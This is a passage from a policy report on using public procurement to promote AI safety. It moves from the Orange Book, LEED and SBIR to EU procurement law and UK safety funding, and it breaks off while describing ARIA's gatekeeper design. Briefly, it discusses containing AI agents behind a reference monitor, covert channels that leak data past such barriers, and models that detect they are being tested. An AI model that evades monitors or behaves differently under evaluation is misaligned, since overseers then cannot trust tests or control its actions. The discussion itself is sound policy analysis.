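LOCK's records provide rare data on the cost and results of this work. Formal methods added about 58% to the cost of the security-critical software and uncovered 68% of the flaws found in LOCK's critical security mechanisms. But in a military email system the same team built on LOCK, only 14% of all the flaws found were of a kind that formal methods could detect. Smith points out that a proof's value depends on how many of the system's essential properties the model includes.

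### How purchasing was supposed to create demand

The NSA's National Computer Security Center in effect ran one acceptance test for every agency. It published an Evaluated Products List naming the products that had passed. It also wrote guidelines for officials preparing tenders, and its *Computer Security Contract Data Requirements List and Data Item Description Tutorial* mentions a volume of ready-made contract language for specifying products on the list.

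Staff expected companies to have their existing products rated at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then earn higher ratings as the market grew. They called B1 "training wheels". They assumed commercial customers would want the stricter controls. The centre wanted as many suppliers as possible to take part.

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher: Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, which had an A1 rating. The government had already begun to concentrate on C2. In July 1987 NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, issued the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*. It gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring shared computers up to at least C2 if the machines held classified or sensitive information and their users had different permissions. The policy became known by the slogan "C2 by '92".

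Lipner thinks it worked, partly because most companies had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency would have found it hard to buy one without the rating. But many of the products arrived late. Of the 76 evaluations at all levels between 1984 and 1998, companies had completed only 30 by the end of 1992. They completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995.

### Evaluations slower than products

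The System Development Corporation began work in 1984 on Blacker, a set of devices to protect a military network. Blacker received an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation, and few vendors can delay a commercial product that long.

Even a C2 evaluation could take years. Windows NT 4.0 completed its evaluation in December 1999, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). The system was four years old by then, according to the trade journalist Menke's *If you need C2 security, you'll have to stick with NT 4.0* (2000). Agencies with a strict C2 requirement would have to wait at least two more years to adopt its successor, Windows 2000.

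The rating was narrow as well as late. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* explains that it covered one version with a particular service pack and one security patch, on certain Compaq computers, in six configurations. The laboratory had started work three service packs earlier. Windows NT 3.5 had earned its own C2 rating in August 1995, but MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in the summer of 1996 that rating still applied only to stand-alone machines with floppy drives disabled.

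Companies also found it hard to predict what evaluators would accept. The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked on computer security for years and shared an understanding of terms such as "named object". Different people applied the criteria, and they argued with companies over questions such as whether a communication channel between two programs was a named object. Lipner counts more than 2,500 entries in an online forum that the centre set up for questions about the criteria. Evaluators also began to demand extensive design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the published requirements were minimal. Companies hired staff or contractors to write these documents, which did little to guide the engineers.

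### A market that stayed small

Digital Equipment conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. Full trials with outside users didn't begin until late 1989. The trials went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because he didn't expect it to make money.

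By then, the intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The product was also designed for many people sharing one computer, while customers were moving to individual workstations. Digital planned to fix all of this, but Lipner told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the company couldn't convince itself that sales would ever repay the cost.

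He also blamed export controls, which he thought would have interfered with many sales, even to close NATO allies. The government restricted exports because it didn't want foreign experts examining the systems in detail, and because good security abroad would make American eavesdropping harder. But the restrictions also shrank the market for secure systems that the government was trying to create.

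Government buyers didn't always insist on security either. The 1987 policy let a department exempt a system, with a written explanation, if compliance would cost too much, be technically unsound or delay the department's work. One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewees recalled that buyers at the upper end of the market issued tenders implying strong security requirements, then waived or weakened them. A buyer could usually get a cheaper and more modern system by accepting less security. Each lost sale left the developer of a secure product with fewer customers to share the cost, so the product became harder to afford.

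Faster evaluation would have helped, but probably not enough. SCOMP had its A1 rating by 1985, two years after the Orange Book came out, but Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version. When the company planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell did no further formal work and aimed for B3. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and then gave it to a security consultancy that Walker had founded.

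### Criteria written for one threat

Systems in the upper security classes were expensive, but many customers would not have wanted them even at a lower price, because the Orange Book concentrated on preventing the disclosure of secrets. Banks worried more about somebody altering their records, and they had no equivalent of the military's system of clearances.

Schaefer, a contributor to the criteria, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes applied explicitly to stand-alone computers. Networks soon made that focus obsolete. Even the armed forces had trouble with the label rules. In an experiment with military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system that followed them strictly was almost unusable. Developers could make exceptions for particular programs, but every exception weakened the mathematical guarantee.

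Another problem was that higher classes required both more security functions and more evidence that they worked, so a company could not earn a high rating for a simple product with one function and very strong proof. European governments wrote criteria that rated the two separately, and companies that sold in both Europe and the United States had to be evaluated twice. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both systems and largely followed the European approach.

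The new scheme kept the heavy documentation at first. Meanwhile, independent researchers were finding security holes in commercial software, and products that had passed evaluation did no better under attack than the rest, which is probably the most damaging evidence against the approach. Lipner reports that the member countries eventually replaced detailed examination with narrow lists of features and tests for them. In 2014 the American branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

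### Did C2 improve ordinary software?

The best case for the Orange Book rests on its lower classes. Most major manufacturers sought a C2 rating, and the features it required, such as individual logins and audit records, are common today. According to the National Academies, the criteria also spurred several attempts to make the Unix operating system more secure. Evaluators could influence a design directly, and during the NT 4.0 evaluation they could request changes to any part of the product. Microsoft also gave them its full source code, so the process made software more transparent, at least to the government's experts. Some of the high-security research also reached the market when LOCK's architecture became the basis of a commercial firewall called Sidewinder.

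It is less clear how much of this the government caused. Lipner calls it an open question whether companies would have added the C2 features anyway. Some already had. Two competing security packages for IBM mainframes, ACF2 and IBM's own RACF, were evaluated in 1984. ACF2 prevented new files from exposing data left behind by deleted ones, and it received a C2 rating. RACF lacked this control because IBM's engineers thought it would slow the computer too much, and it received only C1. The government could reward a feature that some products already offered, but it had far less success when it wanted companies to rebuild an operating system around a new core. Lipner judges the programme as a whole negatively.

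### The Ada requirement

The Defense Department also tried to change how its contractors wrote software. In the 1970s its projects used hundreds of programming languages, so it commissioned a common replacement called Ada. Ada's strict rules let the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, catch many mistakes before the program runs. From 1987 the department required Ada for weapons and command systems, and Congress later put a version of the requirement into law.

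Compliance with the Ada requirement was much easier to check than compliance with the Orange Book. Anyone can see which language a program is written in, and the department had a standard set of tests for compilers. Contractors also wrote much of this software for the military alone, which gave the department more power over them than over Microsoft or IBM. Still, managers could obtain waivers, and most commercial programmers chose other languages, which made Ada programmers and tools harder to find. The department dropped the requirement in 1997. Ada is still used in some aircraft and railway systems, where a software failure can kill people.

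### What carries over to AI models

C2's features transfer easily to AI because they belong to the ordinary software around a model. A buyer can require an AI supplier to identify each user, log what the model does and keep one customer's data away from another's.

The reference monitor may be more useful still. In 1967 Bernard Peters, an NSA official, told a computing conference that a secure system must treat the programs it runs as hostile. A buyer could treat an AI agent the same way and require that it reach files, networks and bank accounts only through a small piece of separately verified software. Nobody would have to prove anything about the model itself. This barrier wouldn't stop a chatbot from explaining to an authorised user how to make a nerve agent. It would also leak a little information through covert channels, in which a program passes on a secret indirectly, for instance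 by keeping the processor busy at agreed times. Designers of military systems never managed to eliminate these channels.

A1 does not carry over to a frontier model. Developers of A1 systems could state their security rule in mathematics, and they had a design written by engineers. A frontier model's behaviour comes from trained weights that no human-written design explains, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer. Researchers can prove narrow facts about some neural networks, such as that a small change to an image will not alter its label. They can't yet prove that a frontier model will refuse every dangerous request, although the British research agency ARIA has funded work on mathematical guarantees for AI. Better theorem-proving software would not be enough, because it needs an exact statement to prove.

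That leaves the buyer with testing, which is weaker evidence, especially if a model detects signs that it is being tested. Delays would also matter more than they did for operating systems, because developers now replace frontier models within months. An evaluation as slow as the one for Windows NT 4.0 would end several model generations too late. A rating for one exact version would expire with the next update, unless the supplier agreed to keep the old model running for the government.

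## Green buildings and Air Force research: two measured effects of public buying

The Orange Book's effect on ordinary software is hard to judge because nobody knows which security features Microsoft or IBM would have added without it. Economists have better estimates of what happened when a group of California cities bought green buildings and when the US Air Force bought research from small companies. In both cases, they could compare the companies or cities affected by the purchases with similar ones that were not.

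### Green city halls and private builders

In the early 2000s, some Californian cities began to require that their own new buildings meet an environmental standard. Most chose LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a certificate from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. A developer earns points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up polluted land, and more points bring a higher grade. Irvine's 2005 rule, for example, covered new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet. The cities' requirements did not apply to private developments.

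Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, asked whether private developers in these cities adopted LEED anyway. Cities with a rule were larger, richer and greener to begin with than the rest of California, so the two economists matched them with cities of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses, a hybrid car they used as a sign of environmental taste. This gave them 26 cities with a rule and 180 without. The two groups were also alike in income, education and solar installations, which the matching had not used. Los Angeles, San Francisco and five other cities were dropped because they had no suitable match.

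For each year that a city's rule had been in force, private developers registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification. That is a large effect, since the average city in the comparison had 7.4 private registrations in total between 2001 and 2008. The number of architects, contractors and other professionals who had passed the LEED exam rose by about nine a year, compared with an average total of 41, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

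The results from neighbouring cities are more persuasive because a city with a green rule had no control over permits there. Within its own borders, it might also have sped up permits for green projects, which could explain the extra private buildings. Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 neighbouring cities with 291 matched ones and found a yearly increase of about 12% in private registrations and 10% in accredited professionals. The absolute numbers are small, at roughly one extra building per neighbouring city every seven years.

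The estimates are less certain when the economists also compare each city with its own past. The effects in cities with a rule remain positive, but chance could explain them. The effects in neighboring cities are more robust, but professionals there were already seeking accreditation at a faster rate before the rules began. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that these professionals were responding to public debate about the coming rules. Those regions may instead have been moving toward green building regardless of the rules.

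### Why the standard spread

The rules didn't have a larger effect in cities whose residents already cared about the environment, which suggests that they didn't work by making people aware of LEED. They also didn't have a larger effect in small markets, which suggests that the extra demand didn't mainly push existing suppliers to cut their prices.

Simcoe and Toffel favour a third explanation, that architects and contractors had little reason to learn LEED without customers who wanted it, while developers were reluctant to commission LEED buildings without experienced professionals. A city that had to certify its own buildings was a guaranteed customer, which gave professionals a reason to take the exam. Private developers could then hire them too.

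This explanation requires that more professionals lead to more green buildings, and that more green buildings lead to more professionals. To test the first link, Simcoe and Toffel looked at rules in cities 25 to 50 miles from the developers they studied. Such a rule could increase the number of accredited architects working across a region, but was unlikely to influence a local developer in other ways. Where distant rules had increased the supply of professionals, private developers registered more buildings. To test the second link, they used differences in the amount of construction, and estimated that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. Evidence for both links doesn't prove that the market was stuck in this way.

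A developer who registers is only declaring an intention to seek certification, and Simcoe and Toffel did not measure the environmental results. They cite an engineering study which found that 121 certified buildings used 25–30% less energy than comparable ones, but the owners volunteered the data. We can therefore be more confident that the rules spread certification than that they saved energy.

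A standard can also have unwanted effects when a government adopts it. Suppliers may aim just above the pass mark, including some who would otherwise have done better. The market may also settle on the wrong standard, especially if an industry wrote it to head off stricter regulation. Simcoe and Toffel could not tell whether the cities had locked builders into LEED or had joined the most popular scheme.

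### Companies that chose their own topic

The Air Force's purchases came through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme that Congress created in 1982. Eleven federal agencies now fund it with 3.2% of their budgets for outside research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A company first receives a small award to show that an idea is feasible, and can then apply for a larger one to build a prototype.

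Under the Air Force's conventional topics, officials described the product they wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open topics, which let companies propose any technology they thought it might need. A first conventional award paid about $150,000 for nine months of work, while a first open award paid about $50,000 for three months.

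*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared what happened to winners and losers of each kind. Evaluators independently scored every proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the highest total down until the money ran out. Companies just above and just below the cutoff had nearly the same score, so luck played a large part in which of them won. If the winners then did better, the award was probably the reason. An evaluator would have struggled to push a favourite above the cutoff, because the three scores often disagreed and many losers had beaten a winner on at least one of them.

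The main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. The calculation uses all of them but gives more weight to those near the line. The table shows how much winning changed a company's chance of each outcome by January 2023, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Share of all applicants | Effect of a conventional award | Effect of an open award |
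|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent drawing on unusually varied fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| At least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Open awards did better on the first four measures, although they paid a third as much. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. For military contracts, for example, the gap between the two kinds of award is 20 points, with a standard error of almost 10. But the pattern is similar when Howell and colleagues keep only the two companies on either side of each line.

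A conventional award seems to have increased only a company's chance of winning more SBIR awards. In a larger sample going back to 2003, this effect is smaller, at about three percentage points, but statistically clearer. Critics call companies that live on such awards "SBIR mills". Open awards had no such effect, though the programme may have been too new for mills to form. Congress has since required agencies to cap the number of proposals a company can submit, starting in the 2027 financial year. *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the cap as an attempt to fix the problem of mills.

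### Was it the freedom or the companies?

Open topics attracted different applicants. According to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022), 43% of the companies that won open awards had no earlier federal contracts, compared with 14% of the winners of conventional awards. Anduril, a defence start-up, won its first US government contract through an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. Perhaps companies like this would have made good use of any award, whether the topic was open or conventional.

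Howell and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. The benefits of open awards were not concentrated among young or small companies. Among 507 companies that had applied for conventional awards before applying for an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 16 percentage points, although the effect on venture capital was weak.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing vaguer and more specific topics within the conventional programme. Howell and colleagues measured a topic's vagueness by how much the proposals for it differed from one another. Winning raised a company's chance of a patent by about seven percentage points more in the vaguest third of topics than in the rest. Howell had earlier found strong benefits from SBIR awards at the Energy Department, whose topics are generally broader than the Air Force's.

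Conventional winners were no more likely to get a further Air Force contract, which the Air Force needs before it can put an SBIR product into use. For a buyer that wanted a better coating, this may be a better test than patents or venture capital, but it is imperfect too, because the contract did not have to be for the same technology. Rathje worked for the Air Force. SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology companies, complained that an earlier version of the paper did not compare the new programme with the traditional one. The later version estimates the effects of both together.

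Open topics accounted for about half of all awards in the 2023 financial year, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). But data from other agencies can't yet settle the question, because agencies label their topics inconsistently and their records of which products reached the market are too unreliable for a comparison.

### When should the buyer specify?

Private builders adopted LEED, the standard that the Californian cities named, but the Air Force named products and got little measurable innovation. These results are compatible because the cities only needed more people to use an existing standard, while the Air Force wanted things that nobody had made, and companies often knew more than officials about what was possible. LEED also left architects a good deal of freedom to choose which features to collect points for.

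Private demand probably mattered in both cases. LEED buildings rented for about 3–5% more than others, so a developer could profit from certification without selling to a city. A coating for advanced military aircraft has few buyers outside the military, whereas open awards encouraged companies to adapt something they were already developing for private customers. The advantage of open awards was larger among companies outside aerospace and defence. For later military contracts, it was 16 percentage points in that group, compared with 9 in the full sample.

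This suggests that a public buyer of AI might specify the result it wants and let the developer choose the method. Leaving the goal open too would be risky, because a company that chooses its own project will usually choose one with a commercial future, and a limit on what its model will do for paying customers may have no commercial future. Open topics also work against the hope that procurement will reduce the number of teams. GAO found that, at the agencies with data, open topics attracted a higher share of first-time applicants, which is what most supporters of open topics want.

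### Why a frontier developer might not respond

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to markets where the government is a small customer, the product brings few direct benefits, or the standards are already mature. They cite an estimate that governments account for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction. Frontier developers earn most of their money from private customers. A safety feature doesn't necessarily let them charge more, although one that makes a model more reliable might.

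LEED spread through many separate businesses that were waiting for one another to act. By 2010, more than 6,000 people in Californian architecture alone held LEED accreditation. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each makes the main design decisions itself, so a public buyer has no similar deadlock to break. It would have to persuade a few companies that have many other customers.

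The Air Force result applies even less to frontier developers. The average open applicant had 18 employees, and a $50,000 award could help it convince investors that the military was interested. The same sum would make no difference to a company that spends billions on computing. SBIR also excludes companies with more than 500 employees, including the largest developers.

Certifying a model is also harder than certifying a building. An inspector can check that a building has bike racks, and they will probably still be there next year, whereas tests of a model are incomplete and the model may soon change. Even with LEED, the link between certification and energy savings is uncertain, and energy use is much easier to measure than a model's safety.

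Public buying might have more influence on the companies that test AI than on those that build it. Independent testers may hesitate to hire and train specialists until they have paying customers, much as architects hesitated to learn LEED. If agencies bought only models that an outside tester had examined, they would create some demand for testing, and private customers could use the same testers. This is speculative, and the requirement would help only if the tests were good enough to be worth paying for.

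## European rules for buying innovation and AI

Pre-commercial procurement and the innovation partnership, the two European instruments that Naudé and Dimitri named, differ mainly in whether the buyer must hold a new competition before ordering the results of the research in quantity. Pre-commercial procurement requires one, whereas an innovation partnership includes the order from the start.

### Buying research in stages

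In a pre-commercial procurement, a buyer describes a problem and pays several companies to work on it at the same time. The European Commission's *Pre-commercial procurement* divides the work into three phases: design, prototyping, and the development and testing of a small batch of first products. The buyer compares the results after each phase and keeps fewer companies for the next one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that some ministries want software that stops an AI agent from opening files it has no permission to read. They could pay five companies €200,000 each for a design, the best three €1 million each for a prototype, and the best two €3 million each for a version to test in real offices, for a total of €10 million. The ministries could reject an insecure design before anyone built it, far earlier than most agencies can test an AI product.

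The companies normally keep the intellectual property, and the buyers keep some rights to use and license the results. Because a company can sell the product elsewhere, it should charge less than it would for exclusive work. The Commission calls this sharing risks and benefits. Letting the company keep the rights is also meant to place the purchase outside the EU's procurement directives. As the Commission explains in its proposal for a *European Innovation Act* (2026), the directives cover research services only if the buyer pays the whole cost and receives all the benefits. The buyer must still respect general principles of EU law, which the Irish government's guidance, *Pre-Commercial Procurement (PCP)*, lists as transparency, equal treatment, open competition, non-discrimination and proportionality.

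EuropeWave, a programme to develop wave-energy machines, is an example of this method. Public agencies in Scotland and the Basque Country ran it with a budget of about €22.5 million, partly from the EU. They paid for seven designs in the first phase, five in the second and three in the third. The finalists were Mocean Energy, the engineering firm IDOM and a subsidiary of Carnegie Clean Energy. According to a call for proposals on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, several devices reached roughly level 6 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, which means a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions. The call is for further work to bring wave energy to market, so EuropeWave improved the prototypes but had not yet led to a product.

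A European Commission (2007) working document puts a separate commercial tender after the last phase of pre-commercial procurement, so a company can win every phase and still lose the sale to a rival. This makes pre-commercial procurement a weak version of the second prize in Naudé and Dimitri's model, since it covers research costs but doesn't guarantee a customer.

Pre-commercial procurement is also a small part of public spending. More than 1,000 public buyers have used it, according to *Legal Aspects of PCP Calls* (2026), a presentation from the European bioenergy platform ETIP Bioenergy. But all public purchases of research in the EU, pre-commercial or otherwise, come to about €17 billion a year, or 0.6% of public procurement. The Commission puts the share at 3.5% in the United States and 5% in South Korea.

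### Research and purchase in one contract

Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public contracts, introduced the innovation partnership. This is a single procedure for developing a new product and then buying it (the Commission's Public Buyers Community, 2025). A buyer can use it only if the market doesn't offer what the buyer needs. The buyer negotiates with bidders, chooses one or more partners, and agrees with them on a performance level and a maximum cost. If the finished product reaches that level within that cost, the buyer can order it without another tender.

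A sister directive sets almost the same rules for utilities and railways. Under its *Article 49 Innovation partnership*, the parties set intermediate targets and the buyer pays in instalments. After each phase, the buyer may end the partnership or drop some partners, but only if it announced this possibility in the tender documents.

In 2016 the French railway SNCF formed an innovation partnership with the manufacturer Alstom to develop a high-speed train that would cost less to buy and run. Two years later SNCF ordered 100 of the trains for about €2.7 billion, an order large enough to justify Alstom's work on a design made to SNCF's needs. The trains were due in 2023 but had still not entered service at the end of 2025. Because SNCF had only one partner, it had no second prototype to turn to.

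The agreed performance level is the attractive part for a buyer that wants safety built into an AI system. It works as an acceptance test that both sides know before the research starts, and a large order depends on passing it. But the parties have to define the test years ahead. SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, complains in its *Position Paper Public Procurement* (2025) that the directive's limits on changing a signed contract obstruct real innovation. Such limits would be a serious problem in AI, where a test written in 2024 could easily have missed the main risks of the agents on sale in 2026.

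### More teams, or the same number

Pre-commercial procurement requires several teams at the start, so a buyer can't use it to reduce their number at that stage. The Irish guidance rules out using it with a single supplier. ETIP Bioenergy lists attracting new companies and creating a competitive supply base among the method's aims. The buyer eliminates some companies after each phase, but they keep their staff and intellectual property and can look for money elsewhere.

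An innovation partnership can have one partner, which is closer to what Naudé and Dimitri had in mind. But choosing one partner doesn't stop its competitors from developing similar products for other buyers. While Alstom worked for SNCF, Siemens went on developing high-speed trains for other railways. Similarly, Google would be very unlikely to stop training models because a European ministry had chosen Mistral, the French AI developer.

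A partnership might reduce the number of teams if rival laboratories bid together and pooled their research. The buyer could encourage this by offering a contract too large for any of them to carry out alone. Competition law could prevent it, though, since companies that could bid separately aren't always allowed to bid jointly.

### What a buyer may demand

European law limits the conditions a public buyer can attach to an ordinary contract. The buyer must treat bidders equally, and its requirements must be proportionate and linked to the subject of the contract (what it is buying).

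The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to electricity in 2003. Austria had invited bids to supply government offices with an expected 22.5 gigawatt-hours a year, and it awarded 45% of the marks for renewable electricity that a bidder could supply beyond that amount. The court accepted the 45% weight but rejected the criterion, because the extra electricity would go to other customers and so had nothing to do with the contract. It also held that a buyer can't award marks for a claim it can't verify, which would be a problem for many promises about AI safety.

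The link can still extend to how a supplier makes the product. In a 2012 case about coffee machines for a Dutch province, the court accepted that a buyer may give marks for fair-trade coffee, even though fair trade doesn't change the coffee itself. But it ruled against a requirement that suppliers run their business in a socially responsible way, because bidders couldn't tell what they had to do. The preamble to the 2014 directive likewise rules out conditions on a bidder's general corporate policy.

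An employment office buying a chatbot that runs on a frontier model can ask for documentation of the model, the results of discrimination tests, and information on where the training data came from. These all concern the product or how the developer made it. It is doubtful that the office could lawfully require the developer to publish tests of its unreleased models, devote a fixed share of its computing power to safety, or stop training larger systems. Those conditions would apply to the company's whole research programme, most of which has nothing to do with the chatbot.

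This is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow the AGI race through procurement. Gan's model suggests that a buyer would have to limit how fast laboratories work, and such a limit is among the hardest conditions to link to a contract for a chatbot.

Public buyers can partly get around the rule because a developer usually trains one base model and sells it to everybody. A requirement about how that model is trained therefore concerns the product being bought, and it also affects every other customer.

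Buying research also changes which conditions a government can set, because the research is then the subject of the contract. A government that paid for a training run could set conditions on the whole run, including its speed and what the team publishes, as long as it treated bidders fairly. It would have no similar right over research that the company paid for itself.

### Model clauses for AI contracts

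A small authority may know roughly what it can demand but not how to write it into a contract. In March 2025, a Commission-backed group of public buyers published updated standard clauses for AI contracts, based on terms that the city of Amsterdam drew up in 2018. The clauses come in a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk and a light version for other systems. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the clauses largely follow the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

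Take a city that buys software to rank applicants for social housing, and uses the full version.

- **Risk management.** The supplier has to identify foreseeable harms, such as ranking single parents too low, reduce them, and repeat the exercise during the contract.
- **Data.** The training and test data must be relevant and representative, and the supplier has to look for bias in them.
- **Documentation.** The city receives technical documents and instructions for use. The software also keeps logs, so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened.
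- **Human oversight.** Officials must be able to understand a ranking, override it and switch the system off.
- **Explanation.** If a rejected applicant asks why, the supplier must help the city to name the main factors and say what would have changed the result.
- **Audit.** The city can check whether the supplier is keeping to the clauses, or send an outside auditor, and the supplier has to cooperate.

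The duty to explain is probably the most demanding. A supplier can meet it fairly easily if the software produces a ranking by adding up points for income and family size. If a large language model produces the ranking, the supplier can prompt the model to explain it, but the explanation may not describe what determined the result.

The light version covers many of the same topics. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* lists transparency, risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity among the supplier's obligations, but buyers can customise the clauses heavily. Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, a commentary on the 2023 edition, expected most AI purchases to fall under the light version, which would leave buyers to decide which clauses to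 use and which technical standards to cite. Authorities without specialists may make these decisions badly or leave them to the supplier.

The clauses also don't cover acceptance, payment or liability, so a city has to write its own rules on when it may refuse delivery and what happens if the supplier breaks a promise. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the changes in the 2025 update minor and complains that the new commentary hardly explains how to put the clauses into practice or fit them into a wider contract.

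The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are voluntary. The title page describes them as a working document, not an official position, and leaves full responsibility with whoever uses them. It is unclear how many contracts contain the clauses. The Public Buyers Community's *Procurement of AI* page offers them in all EU languages and invites public bodies to pilot them and send feedback. The IAPP article predicts that they will also become a source of good practice for private contracts. That is encouraging, but it concerns the clauses' reputation, and parties can copy a clause into a contract without later enforcing it.

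Even if every authority adopted the clauses, they would mainly improve what a buyer knows about one system. Their design requirements, such as logs and an off switch, mostly apply to the software around a model, much like those of the Orange Book's C2 class.

### The rules under revision

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2014 directives with a single regulation, the Public Procurement Act. The innovation partnership would disappear. A new innovation procedure would replace it, according to *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), an analysis of a July draft by the law firm Clifford Chance. A buyer could start from a social problem instead of a fixed specification, test possible solutions, and then buy directly from whoever succeeded. Suppliers would generally keep their intellectual property, with exceptions for an overriding public interest, according to Loyens & Loeff's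 *From three Directives to one Regulation*.

Quality would have to count for at least 30% of the marks in a tender, unless the buyer explained how it would secure quality in another way. An agency could use those marks to reward AI systems that are easy to audit. But the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules* stresses that buyers would have full discretion over which criteria to apply, so they could also ignore auditability. Criteria would still have to be linked to the subject of the contract. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*, another law firm's summary, reports that the draft accepts indirect links as well as direct ones, which should settle doubts about conditions on a supplier's supply chain. This might help a buyer to ask who labelled a model's training data, but it seems unlikely to give the buyer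 control over a laboratory's other models.

The regulation would not cover research, which the Commission addressed the same day in a separate proposal, the European Innovation Act. That act would turn the practice of pre-commercial procurement into common EU rules. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* says that buyers with justified reasons could depart from competition in phases or from leaving intellectual property with the supplier. A coalition of governments that wanted a single AGI project might use this to fund one team and own the result. It would have to justify doing so, and procurement lawyers are not used to considering the danger of an AGI race as a reason.

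The same proposal would limit the participation of most leading developers. By default, only bidders from the EU and from countries with a relevant agreement, currently those in the European Economic Area and the Western Balkans, could take part. At least half of the research would have to happen in an eligible country. Buyers could admit companies from some other countries if they would otherwise get too few suitable bids or face disproportionate costs. An American laboratory could perhaps bid through a European subsidiary, but a buyer could exclude foreign-controlled companies on security grounds. The EU would therefore have the most influence over European teams, which are not the leading developers.

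None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments were still considering the procurement proposal in late October. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) welcomes the draft's support for free software in innovation projects, but asks that the rights to use, study, share and improve software guide all public software purchases. For AI, those rights would provide much more transparency than documents supplied in confidence. The European Parliament's tracking page, *Public Procurement Act* (2026), gives the end of 2027 as the target for finishing negotiations. The rules would apply two years after entering into force, so they are unlikely to apply before the end of 2029.

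### Paying for a European model

The EU has also begun to fund large models more directly, through contests and grants. In 2024 it chose four companies, Lingua Custodia, Multiverse Computing, Tilde and Unbabel, to share €1 million and 8 million hours of supercomputer time. Each had to either release its model under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings, so a winner could meet the condition and still keep its model private.

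A more ambitious contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, opened in February 2026. Entrants had to propose a language model with more than 400 billion parameters, its adjustable numbers (Petryszyn 2026, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*). In June the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn and including the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The model is to be open source and work in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*. The meaning of "open source" varies widely in AI, and some developers use the term when they publish only a model's weights, which let outsiders run and modify the model but reveal little about the data behind it.

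OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres, has a stricter definition. Its *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* promises data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. The project has a budget of €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU. On 3 December 2026 it announced its first official model, Prelude 9B, and published the weights, training data, code and training logs. Faisal (2026), in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*, notes that no frontier laboratory offers this for its flagship models. Public money can evidently buy a lot of openness from a team that depends on it. But Prelude has only 9 billion parameters, and its makers had no commercial secrets as valuable as those of a frontier laboratory to protect.

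The consortiums bring together organisations that might otherwise have trained separate models, but the EU's contest is an attempt to add a competitor at the frontier. Europe already had one in Mistral, which launched a model with a trillion parameters in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). Open release may add more competitors, since anyone with enough computing power can continue training a published model.

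## British purchases of AI safety research

Britain is paying for research on safe AI design without asking for a frontier model in return. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative science, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI for the government, leads a £27 million fund called the Alignment Project. If either succeeds, public buyers might get a safety test precise enough to write into a specification, which Naudé and Dimitri's proposal lacks.

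### A checker between the AI and the power grid

ARIA (2024) launched its programme with a plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. For a grid, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, including how power flows, how demand varies and how often lines fail.
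2. They state a safety requirement as a number. For example, the AI may add no more than one in a million to the daily chance of a blackout, compared with doing nothing.
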